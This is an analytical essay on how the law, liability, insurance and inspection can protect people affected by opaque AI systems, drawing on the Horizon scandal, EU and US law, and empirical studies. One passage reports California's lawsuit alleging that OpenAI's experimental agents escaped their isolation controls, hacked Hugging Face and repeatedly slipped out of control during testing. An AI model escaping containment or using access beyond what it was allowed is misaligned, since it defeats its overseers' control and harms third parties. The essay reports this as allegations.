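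More than 900 people were convicted of theft, fraud or false accounting between 1999 and 2015 on evidence from Horizon, according to the Law Gazette. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) counts only 90 convictions in the previous 11 years, so the rate rose from about eight a year to more than 50. Cofone and Strandburg would treat such a jump as a reason to investigate. Either Horizon was detecting thefts that used to be missed or it was reporting thefts that never happened, and only someone with access to the system could find out which.

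The subpostmasters used Horizon every day, but the Post Office had chosen it. They couldn't switch to another system without giving up their business, and they saw only part of the data. Fujitsu's staff could see far more and even change branch accounts remotely, which the Post Office denied for years. The Post Office had little reason to look for faults because it collected money when the system showed a shortfall.

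In 2019, in a case brought by 555 claimants, the High Court ruled that errors in Horizon could create false shortfalls. Parliament quashed hundreds of convictions at once in May 2024. The public inquiry reported in July 2025 that 13 people may have killed themselves as a result of the scandal. Lord Beamish, who campaigned for the subpostmasters, told the House of Lords that the Post Office had spent more than £100 million of public money to "defend the indefensible" (Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026)). In March 2026 the Post Office was opposing the first appeal over Capture, an earlier accounting program.

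Horizon could ruin people even if it rarely failed. If 10,000 branches submitted accounts every week and the software reported a false shortfall in one set of accounts out of 10,000, it would be right 99.99% of the time but would still report 52 false shortfalls a year. If 48 subpostmasters a year really stole and the software caught them all, more than half of the people accused would be innocent. A court told only that the system was 99.99% reliable would be badly misled.

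Defenders of opaque AI can fairly object that Horizon was an ordinary program, which Fujitsu's engineers could inspect. Its victims needed information that others already had, and a more readable design would not have helped them if the Post Office had kept it secret. But this difference makes the comparison more worrying for AI, because even full access to a neural network may not reveal the fault. A prediction that someone will reoffend also can't be checked against anything at the time, unlike a missing sum of money, which can be checked against cash and receipts.

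### The presumption that computers work

A change in the law made it harder for subpostmasters to defend themselves. Under a 1984 statute, prosecutors in England and Wales who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer was working properly. The Post Office wanted this rule repealed. The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, recommended repeal in 1997, and it took effect in 2000. Since then, courts have presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it wasn't (Ministry of Justice, *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, 2025).

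A defendant can in theory rebut the presumption. But the evidence that might do so, such as a list of known faults, belongs to the company that runs the system, and the defendant may not know what to ask for. *Proposed Rule of Evidence 707*, a commentary on a draft US rule for machine-generated evidence, describes the same difficulty: a lawyer can challenge a human expert in court, "but how do you impeach a system you know nothing about?"

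In February 2026, the House of Lords debated an amendment that would have restored the 1984 rule. A revised version in March would have abolished the presumption but let courts accept computer evidence that nobody challenged or could reasonably challenge. In other cases, courts would have had to satisfy themselves that the evidence was reliable. Baroness Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment because the government preferred to act through court rules.

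Those rules are likely to be narrower. In its *1 May 2026 minutes*, the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee noted the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring proof in every case that a computer had worked correctly. It approved draft changes for ministers to discuss with the peers, but according to its agenda for the meeting, the changes were meant to encourage compliance with existing conditions for admitting evidence. The committee's next amendments, *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, left the relevant part of the rules unchanged, so the presumption was still in place when most of those amendments took effect on 5 October.

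The committee's concern is reasonable, because many trials involve phone records, card payments and breath tests. But the March amendment would have required proof only if someone had reasonable grounds for a challenge. Lord Arbuthnot, another campaigner for the subpostmasters, cited a letter from the minister saying that France, Germany and India have stricter requirements, and noted that their criminal courts were still functioning.

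The law could also apply the presumption to only some kinds of evidence. PROBabLE Futures (2025), a research project on AI in criminal justice, proposed separating what a program produces from recordings of what people did, and distinguished complex AI systems from software that follows fixed rules. The presumption could then still cover a text message stored on a phone, but not the output of a neural network.

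### Whether people are owed reasons

During the March debate, Baroness Kidron asked how someone harmed by a computer error could contest it without access to the system. Kaminski and Urban, whom Cofone and Strandburg quote, argue more generally that people can't correct a decision if they can't see the data or reasoning behind it. A bank's system may be 99% accurate and still confuse an applicant with somebody of the same name. The bank might never notice the mistake, but the applicant would spot it at once if the bank gave the reason for its decision.

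This argument is about accuracy, because it treats reasons as a way to find mistakes. Rueda, Delgado Rodríguez and colleagues (2022), in *“Just” accuracy?*, go further and argue that people can be owed an explanation even from a very accurate system. Their example is an AI system that helps decide who receives a donated liver. London's comparison with lithium fits a treatment that a doctor can give to everybody who needs it, but a liver given to one patient can't go to another, and the patient who has to wait can reasonably ask why. Rueda and colleagues hold that a fair procedure has to be transparent, free of bias and open to challenge, and that good results don't make up for a procedure that isn't.

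London could reply that unfairness to the waiting patient has to be weighed against lives. Suppose that out of 1,000 recipients, 850 would survive for five years if an opaque system allocated the livers and 830 if a readable one did. Insisting on reasons would then mean 20 more deaths within five years, and those 20 patients also have a claim to fairness. Rueda and colleagues accept that accuracy matters greatly when organs are scarce, and they point out that readable systems are not always less accurate. Their argument is very strong when a readable system is at least as accurate, but when it is much less accurate, it is hard to believe that an explanation is worth the deaths. In that case, the hospital would do better to publish the system's aims and its results for each group of patients.

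### The double-standard objection

Even if people are owed reasons, human decision-makers may not give real ones. *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2019) argues that critics hold AI to an unrealistically high standard because they overestimate how transparent people are. A judge explains a sentence by citing the offence and the defendant's record. Nobody asks the judge to explain what was happening in their brain, and they couldn't if asked. In England, juries convict people without giving any reasons.

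Psychologists have good evidence that people misreport their own reasons. In an experiment that Nisbett and Wilson described in 1977, shoppers picked the best of four pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but 40% of the shoppers chose the one on the far right and only 12% the one on the far left. None of them mentioned position as a reason, and when asked, almost all denied that it had affected their choice. A loan officer who turns down an applicant because of an accent may just as sincerely give the applicant's income as the reason.

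Zerilli and colleagues conclude that explanations of AI decisions should resemble those people give each other, which cite aims and relevant facts. They think a description of the system's internal mechanism is usually the wrong thing to ask for. This is a convincing answer to anyone who demands that a bank explain every calculation in a neural network.

This argument is less convincing as a defence of giving no reasons, because a stated reason can be useful even if it isn't a true account of what went on in someone's head. If a loan officer writes that an applicant's income is below $30,000, the applicant can produce a payslip showing $35,000. The officer then has to change the decision or find another reason, and a manager can compare the reasons with those in similar cases. The bank could do the same with an AI system by promising to reconsider a decision whenever the stated reason turns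 out to be false.

A prejudiced loan officer affects the applicants who come to one desk, and a refused applicant may do better at the next. A bank that uses one AI system for all its branches repeats the same mistake at every branch. But researchers can run the same application through an AI system twice, changing only the applicant's surname, and see whether the answer changes. Nobody can do this properly with a loan officer, who would remember the first application. So it may be reasonable to demand more evidence from AI than from people, partly because its mistakes can spread further and partly because the evidence is easier to get.

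### What people want from a decision

Surveys give some support to both sides. In *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022) questioned 2,475 people in seven studies. Participants wanted AI decisions to be explainable, especially when the stakes were high or resources were scarce. But when they had to choose between an explanation and accuracy, they prioritized accuracy in those same situations.

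People who have more time to think about the question seem to distinguish between settings. Van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021), in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, report on two citizens' juries in England, whose members heard from experts and deliberated for several days. The jurors considered systems ranging from less accurate with a full explanation to more accurate with none. They generally preferred accuracy for diagnosing strokes and matching kidneys to patients, but thought explanations mattered at least as much for recruitment and criminal justice. This fits the comparison with medicines, because a stroke patient and a hospital both want the correct diagnosis, while an employer and a rejected applicant want different things. But the kidney result goes against Rueda and colleagues, whose argument about livers would also apply to kidneys.

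People may value being able to challenge a decision in a way that an explanation can't replace. Yurrita and colleagues (2023) showed 267 people a loan decision and varied whether it came with an explanation, human oversight and a way to contest it. Explanations made people feel better informed, but it was the chance to contest the decision that made the procedure seem fairer. In an earlier laboratory study by Lee and colleagues (2019), groups used an algorithm to divide goods among themselves. Explaining the outcome sometimes made it seem fairer and sometimes less fair, but it consistently seemed fairer when the group could adjust it.

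This suggests a bank with an opaque system could still satisfy many applicants by offering a quick and genuine appeal. But an appeal works better with reasons, because otherwise the applicant has to guess what to dispute. Most people in these studies were also imagining a decision that affected somebody else or did them no harm. A majority may accept an opaque system that is right about them, so their approval is weak evidence of what the bank owes the minority the system misjudges.

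### Legal rights to reasons

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The EU's Court of Justice explained what this means in case C-203/22, decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that she was entitled to know, in terms she could understand, how Dun & Bradstreet had actually used her personal data to reach the result. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be enough, but sending her a complicated formula would not.

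The court also ruled that a trade secret does not automatically defeat this right. A company that claims one must show the information to a court or the data protection authority, which decides how much the person may see. Cofone and Strandburg similarly propose adjusting disclosure to its audience.

This right applies mainly to decisions made without meaningful human involvement. The court had ruled in 2023 that a credit score can count as such a decision if the lender relies on it heavily, but a company may still avoid the right by giving a human real influence over the decision. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers more of the decisions to which humans and AI systems both contribute. If an organisation relies on a high-risk AI system for a decision that seriously affects someone, that person can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The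 article was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU legislators agreed that year to postpone the Act's rules for high-risk uses such as lending and hiring to 2 December 2027. Those rules include the definition of a high-risk system on which Article 86 depends, so people probably can't use the right effectively before then.

The United States has no general right of this kind, but it has had one for credit since the 1970s. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its regulations, a lender that refuses an application must generally notify the applicant within 30 days and either give the specific main reasons or explain how to request them. The lender cannot give as its reason only that the applicant's score was too low. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau pointed out in 2022 that the regulations make no exception for models too complex to explain. A lender with an opaque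 model therefore has to use other software to estimate which facts mattered most, and that estimate may be wrong.

Even an accurate notice covers only one decision. If System B wrongly refused a newcomer, her letter might give "length of credit history" as the reason. She could act on that by waiting a few years and applying again. But she could not learn from any number of letters about herself that the bank wrongly refuses creditworthy newcomers 12 times as often as creditworthy residents.

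## Liability and insurance for hidden defects

The law can protect people who cannot judge a product if it makes the seller pay for the harm the product does. The seller then has a reason to look for defects, and nobody else needs to know how the product works. In the credence goods experiments, liability did more for customers than any other rule. But the sellers in those experiments could not escape liability, whereas a real victim has to discover the defect, prove it in court and collect the money.

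### What a seller will spend to prevent harm

Suppose each use of an AI product has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $1 million of harm. The expected harm is $100 per use, so a safety check that would prevent it for $50 per use is worth buying. A seller that has to pay for all the harm will buy the check, and customers will benefit even if they have never heard of it.

Now suppose that victims can prove the defect only 30% of the time. The seller's expected liability falls to $30 per use. It would lose $20 by paying for the check, so it skips it. If v is the chance that a victim wins, p the chance of harm, L the size of the harm and C the cost of the precaution, the seller takes the precaution only if

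v × p × L > C.

With these figures, v has to be above 50%.

Courts could try to make up the difference by awarding more to the victims who do win. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, recommend dividing the harm by the chance that the seller will have to pay. Here that gives an award of about $3.3 million, which brings the expected liability back to $100. But a court would have to know how many victims never proved their case, and nobody has counted those victims when a defect is hidden.

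Some sellers can't pay the damages they owe, a problem the economist Steven Shavell analysed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Suppose each use of a product has a 1 in 10,000 chance of injuring someone. A company that owns $200,000 can't lose more than that, so its expected liability is at most $20 per use, and it will skip a check that costs $50 per use even if every victim wins in court. Two people who build a medical app on somebody else's AI model could easily be in this position. A large company could be too, if one fault harms many people. If a faulty version injures 20,000 users at $1 million each, a developer worth $5 billion can pay only a quarter of what it owes.

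Liability can also discourage products that do more good than harm. A diagnostic tool might find 100 cancers that doctors would have missed but miss 20 that they would have found. The 20 patients may sue, while the 100 owe the developer nothing. Hospitals might pay enough for the tool to cover the claims, but if their budgets are tight, the developer may withdraw it and patients will be worse off. This is a good reason not to treat every error as a defect, but it means a victim has to prove more than that the system was wrong.

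### Proving a defect that leaves no trace

An AI system's opacity hardly matters to liability when the error is plain from its output. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about discounts for bereaved travellers. The tribunal could identify the error by comparing the chatbot's answer with the airline's policy, without knowing why the chatbot gave it.

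A defect is harder to prove in a diagnostic AI system than in a brake disc. An engineer can show a court the crack in a disc, but a missed tumour is weak evidence of a defect, because even a good system misses some. Suppose the sound version of a system misses 50 of every 1,000 tumours, and a faulty update misses the same 50 and 30 others. The fault has harmed 30 of the 80 patients whose tumours were missed, but each of the 80 can show only a 37.5% chance of being one of them. Civil courts usually require at least that a claim is more likely true than not, so all 80 could lose.

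People harmed by drugs have long had the same difficulty proving causation. With AI, unlike with drugs, an expert can run the sound version of the software on the patient's scan and see whether it finds the tumour. Defenders of opaque AI can therefore fairly say that a court may be able to establish causation without an explanation of how the system works. However, the expert needs the scan and both versions of the software, and the developer may hold all three. The method is also less reliable for a chatbot that answers differently each time, or for an AI agent that spent two days on websites that have since changed.

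Information asymmetry between manufacturers and the people they injure has long blocked claims over sophisticated technology, according to a legal commentary on Mondaq.

### The European Union's answer

EU law has made manufacturers liable for defective products since 1985, but it was unclear whether software counted as a product. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, explicitly includes software and applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. It treats a company that sells an AI system under its own name as the manufacturer. Victims don't have to show that the manufacturer was careless. They also don't have to be customers, so a pedestrian hit by a driverless car can claim. The manufacturer cannot use a contract to exclude this liability.

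Victims still have to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive gives them help:

1. A victim who presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order disclosure. The manufacturer must then hand over relevant evidence, within what is necessary and proportionate. The court can keep trade secrets confidential and require the manufacturer to present the evidence in an understandable form.
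2. If the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also presumes this if the product broke safety rules meant to prevent such harm, or obviously malfunctioned.
3. If the case is still excessively difficult to prove, for example because of technical complexity, the victim has to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely.
4. The manufacturer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

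The second rule deals with secrecy, and the third with systems that remain hard to understand after disclosure. If the two rules together raised a victim's chance of success from 30% to 60%, the seller's expected liability in the earlier example would rise to $60, and the $50 check would save the seller more than it cost.

How much the third rule helps will depend on what courts mean by "likely". If they mean more than 50%, the rule won't help the 80 patients, whose chance is 37.5%. It could still help considerably in countries such as Germany, where a judge normally has to be convinced of a fact, not just find it more probable than not.

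Under the directive, a manufacturer also remains responsible for defects in software updates it controls, and for failing to supply updates needed for safety. Courts must consider the effect of a product's ability to keep learning after its release.

A manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time. This defence could reward opacity, since a developer might argue that nobody can read a neural network. That argument ought to fail if ordinary tests would have revealed the problem, because a developer can discover that a system misses cancers on dark skin without knowing why. The argument is more plausible for failures too rare to appear in any practical number of tests, which are also the ones buyers are least able to detect.

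A larger gap is that the directive covers only death, injury (including recognised psychological harm), damage to private property and loss of private data. It does not cover the harm to a creditworthy applicant who is refused a loan or a freelancer who follows bad tax advice. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) makes the same point about AI agents that lose their users' money, and reports that JPMorgan leaves customers to bear such losses. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate directive that would have made it easier to sue over other kinds of harm from AI, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. The new rules therefore support relying on opaque AI in medicine and transport much more than in lending, hiring or justice.

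Each country also has to turn the directive into national law. *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) reports that Germany's new law covers apps, software and AI systems from 9 December. Austria is late. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reported on 4 December that consultation on the Austrian draft had ended on 12 November, but the government had not yet put a bill before parliament. A directive generally doesn't bind private companies until a country has adopted it, so an injured Austrian may have to rely on the old law until then.

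### Lawsuits in the United States

American courts have not settled whether a chatbot is a product. If it is a service, strict product liability doesn't normally apply, and the victim usually has to prove carelessness.

The best-known ruling came in May 2025 in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit that a mother brought after her 14-year-old son killed himself. She alleged that he had become addicted to an app whose AI characters imitate people. The law firm Winston reports that the Florida court treated the app as a product to the extent that the alleged defect was in its design rather than in the ideas or expressions within it. A commentary on Mondaq describes the question as still open. The two accounts are easier to reconcile because the court was deciding only whether the claims could proceed, and the parties settled before it ruled on whether they were true.

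OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is not a product. It made this argument when it asked a federal court to dismiss three suits over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. In a group of private suits that California courts are handling together, it called ChatGPT a "software based service". That description could decide the matter if a judge accepts it, according to the National Law Review.

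On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI. Florida had sued in June. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, identify the main charge as making unfounded safety claims. The states allege that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged delusions, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. They also mention poor tax advice. They want civil penalties, damages and orders to change how ChatGPT works, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims* reports a similar suit from Texas. OpenAI says it has built in protections for children and will keep improving them.

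Opacity is less of an obstacle under consumer protection law, because a state can argue that a company misled people without finding a fault in the neural network. It can compare what the company told the public with what it knew, and both may be in writing. Such suits can also be expensive. Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, notes that the suits against OpenAI came after Meta agreed to pay $18 billion to settle claims about children's safety.

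California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI has acknowledged that its experimental models got around controls meant to isolate them from the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* also alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped, misled the public about its safeguards, and refused to give investigators full details. It adds that OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the state, the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. No court has yet decided whether the state's allegations are true.

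California argues that OpenAI knew its models were unpredictable and tested them in a weak enclosure anyway, which made the attack "entirely foreseeable". It doesn't try to explain why the agents attacked. If courts accept this argument, a developer could not use a model's opacity as an excuse, because people made and understood the decision to run it. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singles the company out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). This may matter if it means that nobody knew a better precaution, but it is also hard to call a danger unforeseeable when a whole industry has recognised it.

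The penalties may be small. California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, which would total $400,000 if a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation. The total could be far higher if the court counted every misled customer. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations and change its practices, which would probably matter more. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that several U.S. senators from both parties want civil and criminal liability for makers and users of advanced models.

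### Insurance as a price on unexplained risk

If 10,000 clinics use AI for diagnosis and each has a 1% chance per year of a $1 million claim, the expected cost is $10,000 per clinic per year. An insurer might charge each clinic $13,000, with the extra $3,000 covering its expenses and the risk of a bad year. If clinics where a doctor checks every result have half as many claims, the insurer can charge them $5,000 less.

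A clinic doesn't need to know why insurance costs more with one AI system than with another, just as Hayek's users of tin didn't need to know why its price had risen. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the US think tank CSIS, argues that firms adopt safer practices to get lower premiums, and that these practices then become cheaper and more widely understood. Insurance also helps with Shavell's problem, because a small company with a policy can pay its victims.

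Insurers don't have to understand the product either. They sold life insurance using tables of deaths by age long before doctors could explain most of those deaths. But they needed those tables, and for AI there are few past claims to build them from. Developers also replace their models so often that old claims may be of little use in predicting new ones. An insurer must also be able to tell whether its customers are being careful. If it charges them all the same premium, an insured seller saves money by dropping the $50 check.

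In November 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that the insurers AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators to let them exclude AI risks from business policies. The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies* describes WR Berkley's proposed exclusion as applying to claims from any use of AI. AIG told regulators in Illinois that generative AI was a wide-ranging technology and that claims would probably increase. It also said it had no plans to use its exclusions yet, according to PYMNTS's *Insurers Uneasy About Covering Corporate AI Risks*. Dennis Bertram of the insurer Mosaic called large language models "too much of a black box." Mosaic covers some software that uses AI, but not the risks of models like ChatGPT.

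The exclusions have since spread. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reported in August that 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions were in force in the United States. No "admitted" policy (one from an insurer licensed by the customer's state) was available to replace the lost cover. In November, *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) found exclusions spreading through both general and professional liability policies, and warned that most customers hadn't checked theirs.

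Many other policies don't mention AI. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) describes a report warning that this could lead to disputes about claims. Exclusions can cause disputes too. *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) quotes John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, as saying that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty". For example, if an employee uses AI to draft a safety manual and a worker is later injured, the insurer and the employer could disagree about whether AI caused the claim.

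A few companies have instead begun to insure AI systems. In 2025 the Canadian start-up Armilla began offering policies, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that pay when an AI system performs worse than it did when Armilla assessed it. If a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95% to 85%, for instance, the policy might cover the resulting claims. Another start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, launched that July to combine insurance with audits of AI agents. These policies are encouraging for defenders of opaque AI, since Armilla prices a system by measuring its results, but they require somebody to do the measuring.

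### Why pooling fails when everyone uses the same model

Insurance works because losses tend to average out across many customers. An insurer can't predict which clinic will have a claim, but it can predict the total for 10,000 unconnected clinics fairly well. The accuracy of that prediction depends on r, the correlation between the clinics' losses, which is 0 if the losses are unconnected and 1 if they always occur together.

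Let s² be the variance of the loss on one policy, a measure of how far it tends to fall from its average. The total loss on n policies has a variance made up of n terms of s² and n(n − 1) terms of rs², one for each ordered pair of policies. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average loss:

[ns² + n(n − 1)rs²] ÷ n² = s²[(1 − r)/n + r].

Selling more policies shrinks the first term in the brackets towards zero but leaves r unchanged. For the clinics, s is about $99,500. The table shows the square root of the variance, which is roughly how far the average loss per clinic would typically be from the expected $10,000.

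| Number of clinics | r = 0 | r = 0.01 | r = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $10,000 | $14,000 | $33,000 |
| 10,000 | $1,000 | $10,000 | $31,000 |
| 1,000,000 | $100 | $10,000 | $31,000 |

With a correlation of only 0.01, the insurer gains almost nothing by growing from 10,000 clinics to a million, and a year with twice the expected claims would not be unusual.

At the extreme, all 10,000 clinics use the same model, and each year there is a 1% chance that a faulty update causes a $1 million claim at every clinic. Each clinic's risk is the same as before, but the insurer now pays nothing in most years and $10 billion in a bad one, about 77 times the $130 million it collects in annual premiums. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the *Financial Times* that insurers could afford a loss of several hundred million dollars at one company, but not 1,000 or 10,000 losses caused by one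 AI provider's mistake. Tom's Hardware's *Major insurers move to avoid liability for AI lawsuits* likewise reports that insurers are retreating mainly because they fear correlated losses.

Insurers cover hurricanes, which damage thousands of houses at once, partly by also insuring houses in places the same hurricane won't reach. An insurer of AI could try covering clinics that use models from different developers, but this helps only if those models fail on different occasions.

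*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the errors of more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models picking wrong answers at random would agree only a third of the time. Models from the same developer or with similar designs made more similar errors. But the larger and more accurate models also had highly correlated errors, even when their developers and designs differed. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) similarly found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve.

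The 60% can't be used as r in the formula, because r would depend on how often models are wrong about the same cases and on how much those errors cost, and test questions don't measure an insurer's losses. But an r of only 0.01 is enough to spoil the pooling in the example, so an insurer can't assume that buying from several developers makes the risks independent. Similarly, an applicant who tries a second bank after the first bank's AI system has turned her down can't assume that the second decision will be independent of the first.

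Most AI mistakes are probably isolated errors like Air Canada's rather than failures like a faulty update at 10,000 clinics, and insurers could pool the isolated errors fairly easily. An exclusion as broad as WR Berkley's removes cover for both. An insurer could instead cover separate errors and cap what it owes for any one faulty version of a model. That would protect most victims, but people harmed in a mass failure would have to claim from the developer, which may not have enough money to pay them all.

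## Inspection by specialists on users' behalf

Liability and insurance deal mostly with harm that has already happened. The markets that defenders of opaque AI cite also have inspectors, who look for dangers before people get hurt. Someone choosing a washing machine in the United States can read *Consumer Reports*, whose publisher buys products anonymously in ordinary shops, tests them and accepts no advertising. The machine probably carries the mark of a safety laboratory such as UL, which began in 1894 with money from insurers who were paying for electrical fires. Regulators review the evidence for a new medicine before anyone may sell it, and examine the design of a new aircraft before it may carry passengers. The consumers Sowell describes can leave the process to specialists partly because some of those specialists don't work for the seller.

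### A medicine that nobody had tested

One poisonous medicine did much to shape the American system of drug approval. Sulfanilamide was an early antibacterial drug that doctors had used safely as a tablet or powder. In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee wanted to sell it as a liquid, and the company's chief chemist found that the drug dissolved well in diethylene glycol, a poisonous chemical related to antifreeze. The company checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and smell but not its safety, because no law required safety tests. More than 100 people died, many of them children.

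Buyers had most of the protections that make it safe to buy a product without understanding it. The company had been in business for about forty years and had a reputation to protect. Sulfanilamide had a good record in other forms. The chemist knew what was in the bottle, but not that it was poisonous. Customers could judge the medicine only by its raspberry taste. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize the bottles only because the label called the product an "elixir", which implied alcohol, and the product contained none.

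In 1938 Congress passed a law that made companies give the FDA evidence of a new drug's safety before selling it. Since 1962 they have also had to prove that the drug works. The case partly supports defenders of opaque AI, because a cheap test on a few animals would have exposed the danger even if nobody knew how diethylene glycol damages the kidneys. But Massengill had no reason to run that test until somebody else could stop it from selling the product.

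### Inspectors who depended on the companies they inspected

Inspection can also fail, as it did with the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing had added software called MCAS that pushed the aircraft's nose down if a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. The software relied on one sensor at a time. In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings triggered the software on flights in Indonesia and Ethiopia, and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

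The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the design, but it lets manufacturers' employees do much of the checking on its behalf because it has too few engineers to do it all. During development, Boeing made MCAS more powerful and extended it to low speeds. The FAA officials who decided what pilots needed to learn didn't know about the extension and agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived those officials. A congressional investigation found a 2016 survey of the Boeing employees who checked aircraft for the FAA, in which 39% of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure.

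MCAS was ordinary software, like Horizon, and the inspectors missed the danger because they relied on Boeing for information. An inspector of AI could easily depend on the developer in the same way.

Credit ratings failed for a more commercial reason. Rating agencies judge how likely a bond is to be repaid. Investors used to pay for the ratings, but in the 1970s the agencies began charging the companies that issue the bonds. One common explanation is that photocopiers had let investors share ratings without paying, much as users would rather read a shared inspection for free. Once issuers were paying, one that disliked a rating could go to another agency. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up after the 2008 crash, found that in 2006 Moody's gave its highest rating to about 30 mortgage-related securities every working day. It later downgraded 83% of them.

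Sellers also pay UL to test their products, and UL has kept a good reputation. One likely reason is that electrical fires are easy to notice and expensive for insurers, so a careless laboratory would soon be found out, whereas bad mortgage securities can look sound for years. UL also has many customers, while a few large banks gave the rating agencies much of their work on these securities. Most high-stakes AI looks more like the securities, because errors are slow to appear and a handful of developers would provide most of the inspectors' income.

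There is good evidence that changing who pays auditors can help. In an experiment published in 2013, the economist Esther Duflo and three co-authors studied pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their own auditors. Those auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but independent measurements put the share at 59%. For some plants, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. False reports of compliance fell by about 80%, and the plants reduced their pollution. Because the researchers made several changes at once, it is hard to tell which mattered most, but a government could copy all of them for audits of AI.

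### Whether explanations could make users their own inspectors

Users would need inspectors less if AI systems could explain each answer well enough for users to spot the bad ones. Users do need help spotting them. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 80% to about 20% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

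The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes an experiment that tested whether explanations stop biased AI from misleading clinicians. In it, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants read the case details of patients with breathing failure and judged its cause. Without AI, their accuracy was 73%. A sound AI model raised it by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points if the model also highlighted the parts of the X-ray it had relied on. A model that researchers had deliberately biased lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without explanations and by 9.1 points with them.

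That small improvement could easily be due to chance. The plausible range runs from about 3 points worse to 7 points better, and even a 7-point improvement would have left the clinicians less accurate than they were without AI. Yet some of the explanations plainly showed that the model was diagnosing pneumonia from irrelevant signs such as low bone density.

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), 308 people answered difficult factual questions with help from an AI whose answers the researchers had prepared. Each answer came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither. The table shows how often people agreed with the AI.

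| What came with the answer | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Without help, people agreed with the AI's wrong answers more often than its right ones, because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. Explanations made people agree more with both. With an explanation, people gave 11 more correct answers per 100 when the AI was right and about 5 fewer when it was wrong, so explanations would improve overall accuracy with any AI that is right more than about 30% of the time. But in a high-stakes setting, one accepted error may do more harm than several correct answers do good. People accepted the fewest wrong answers when they were given sources alone, even though 189 of the 308 participants never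 clicked on one.

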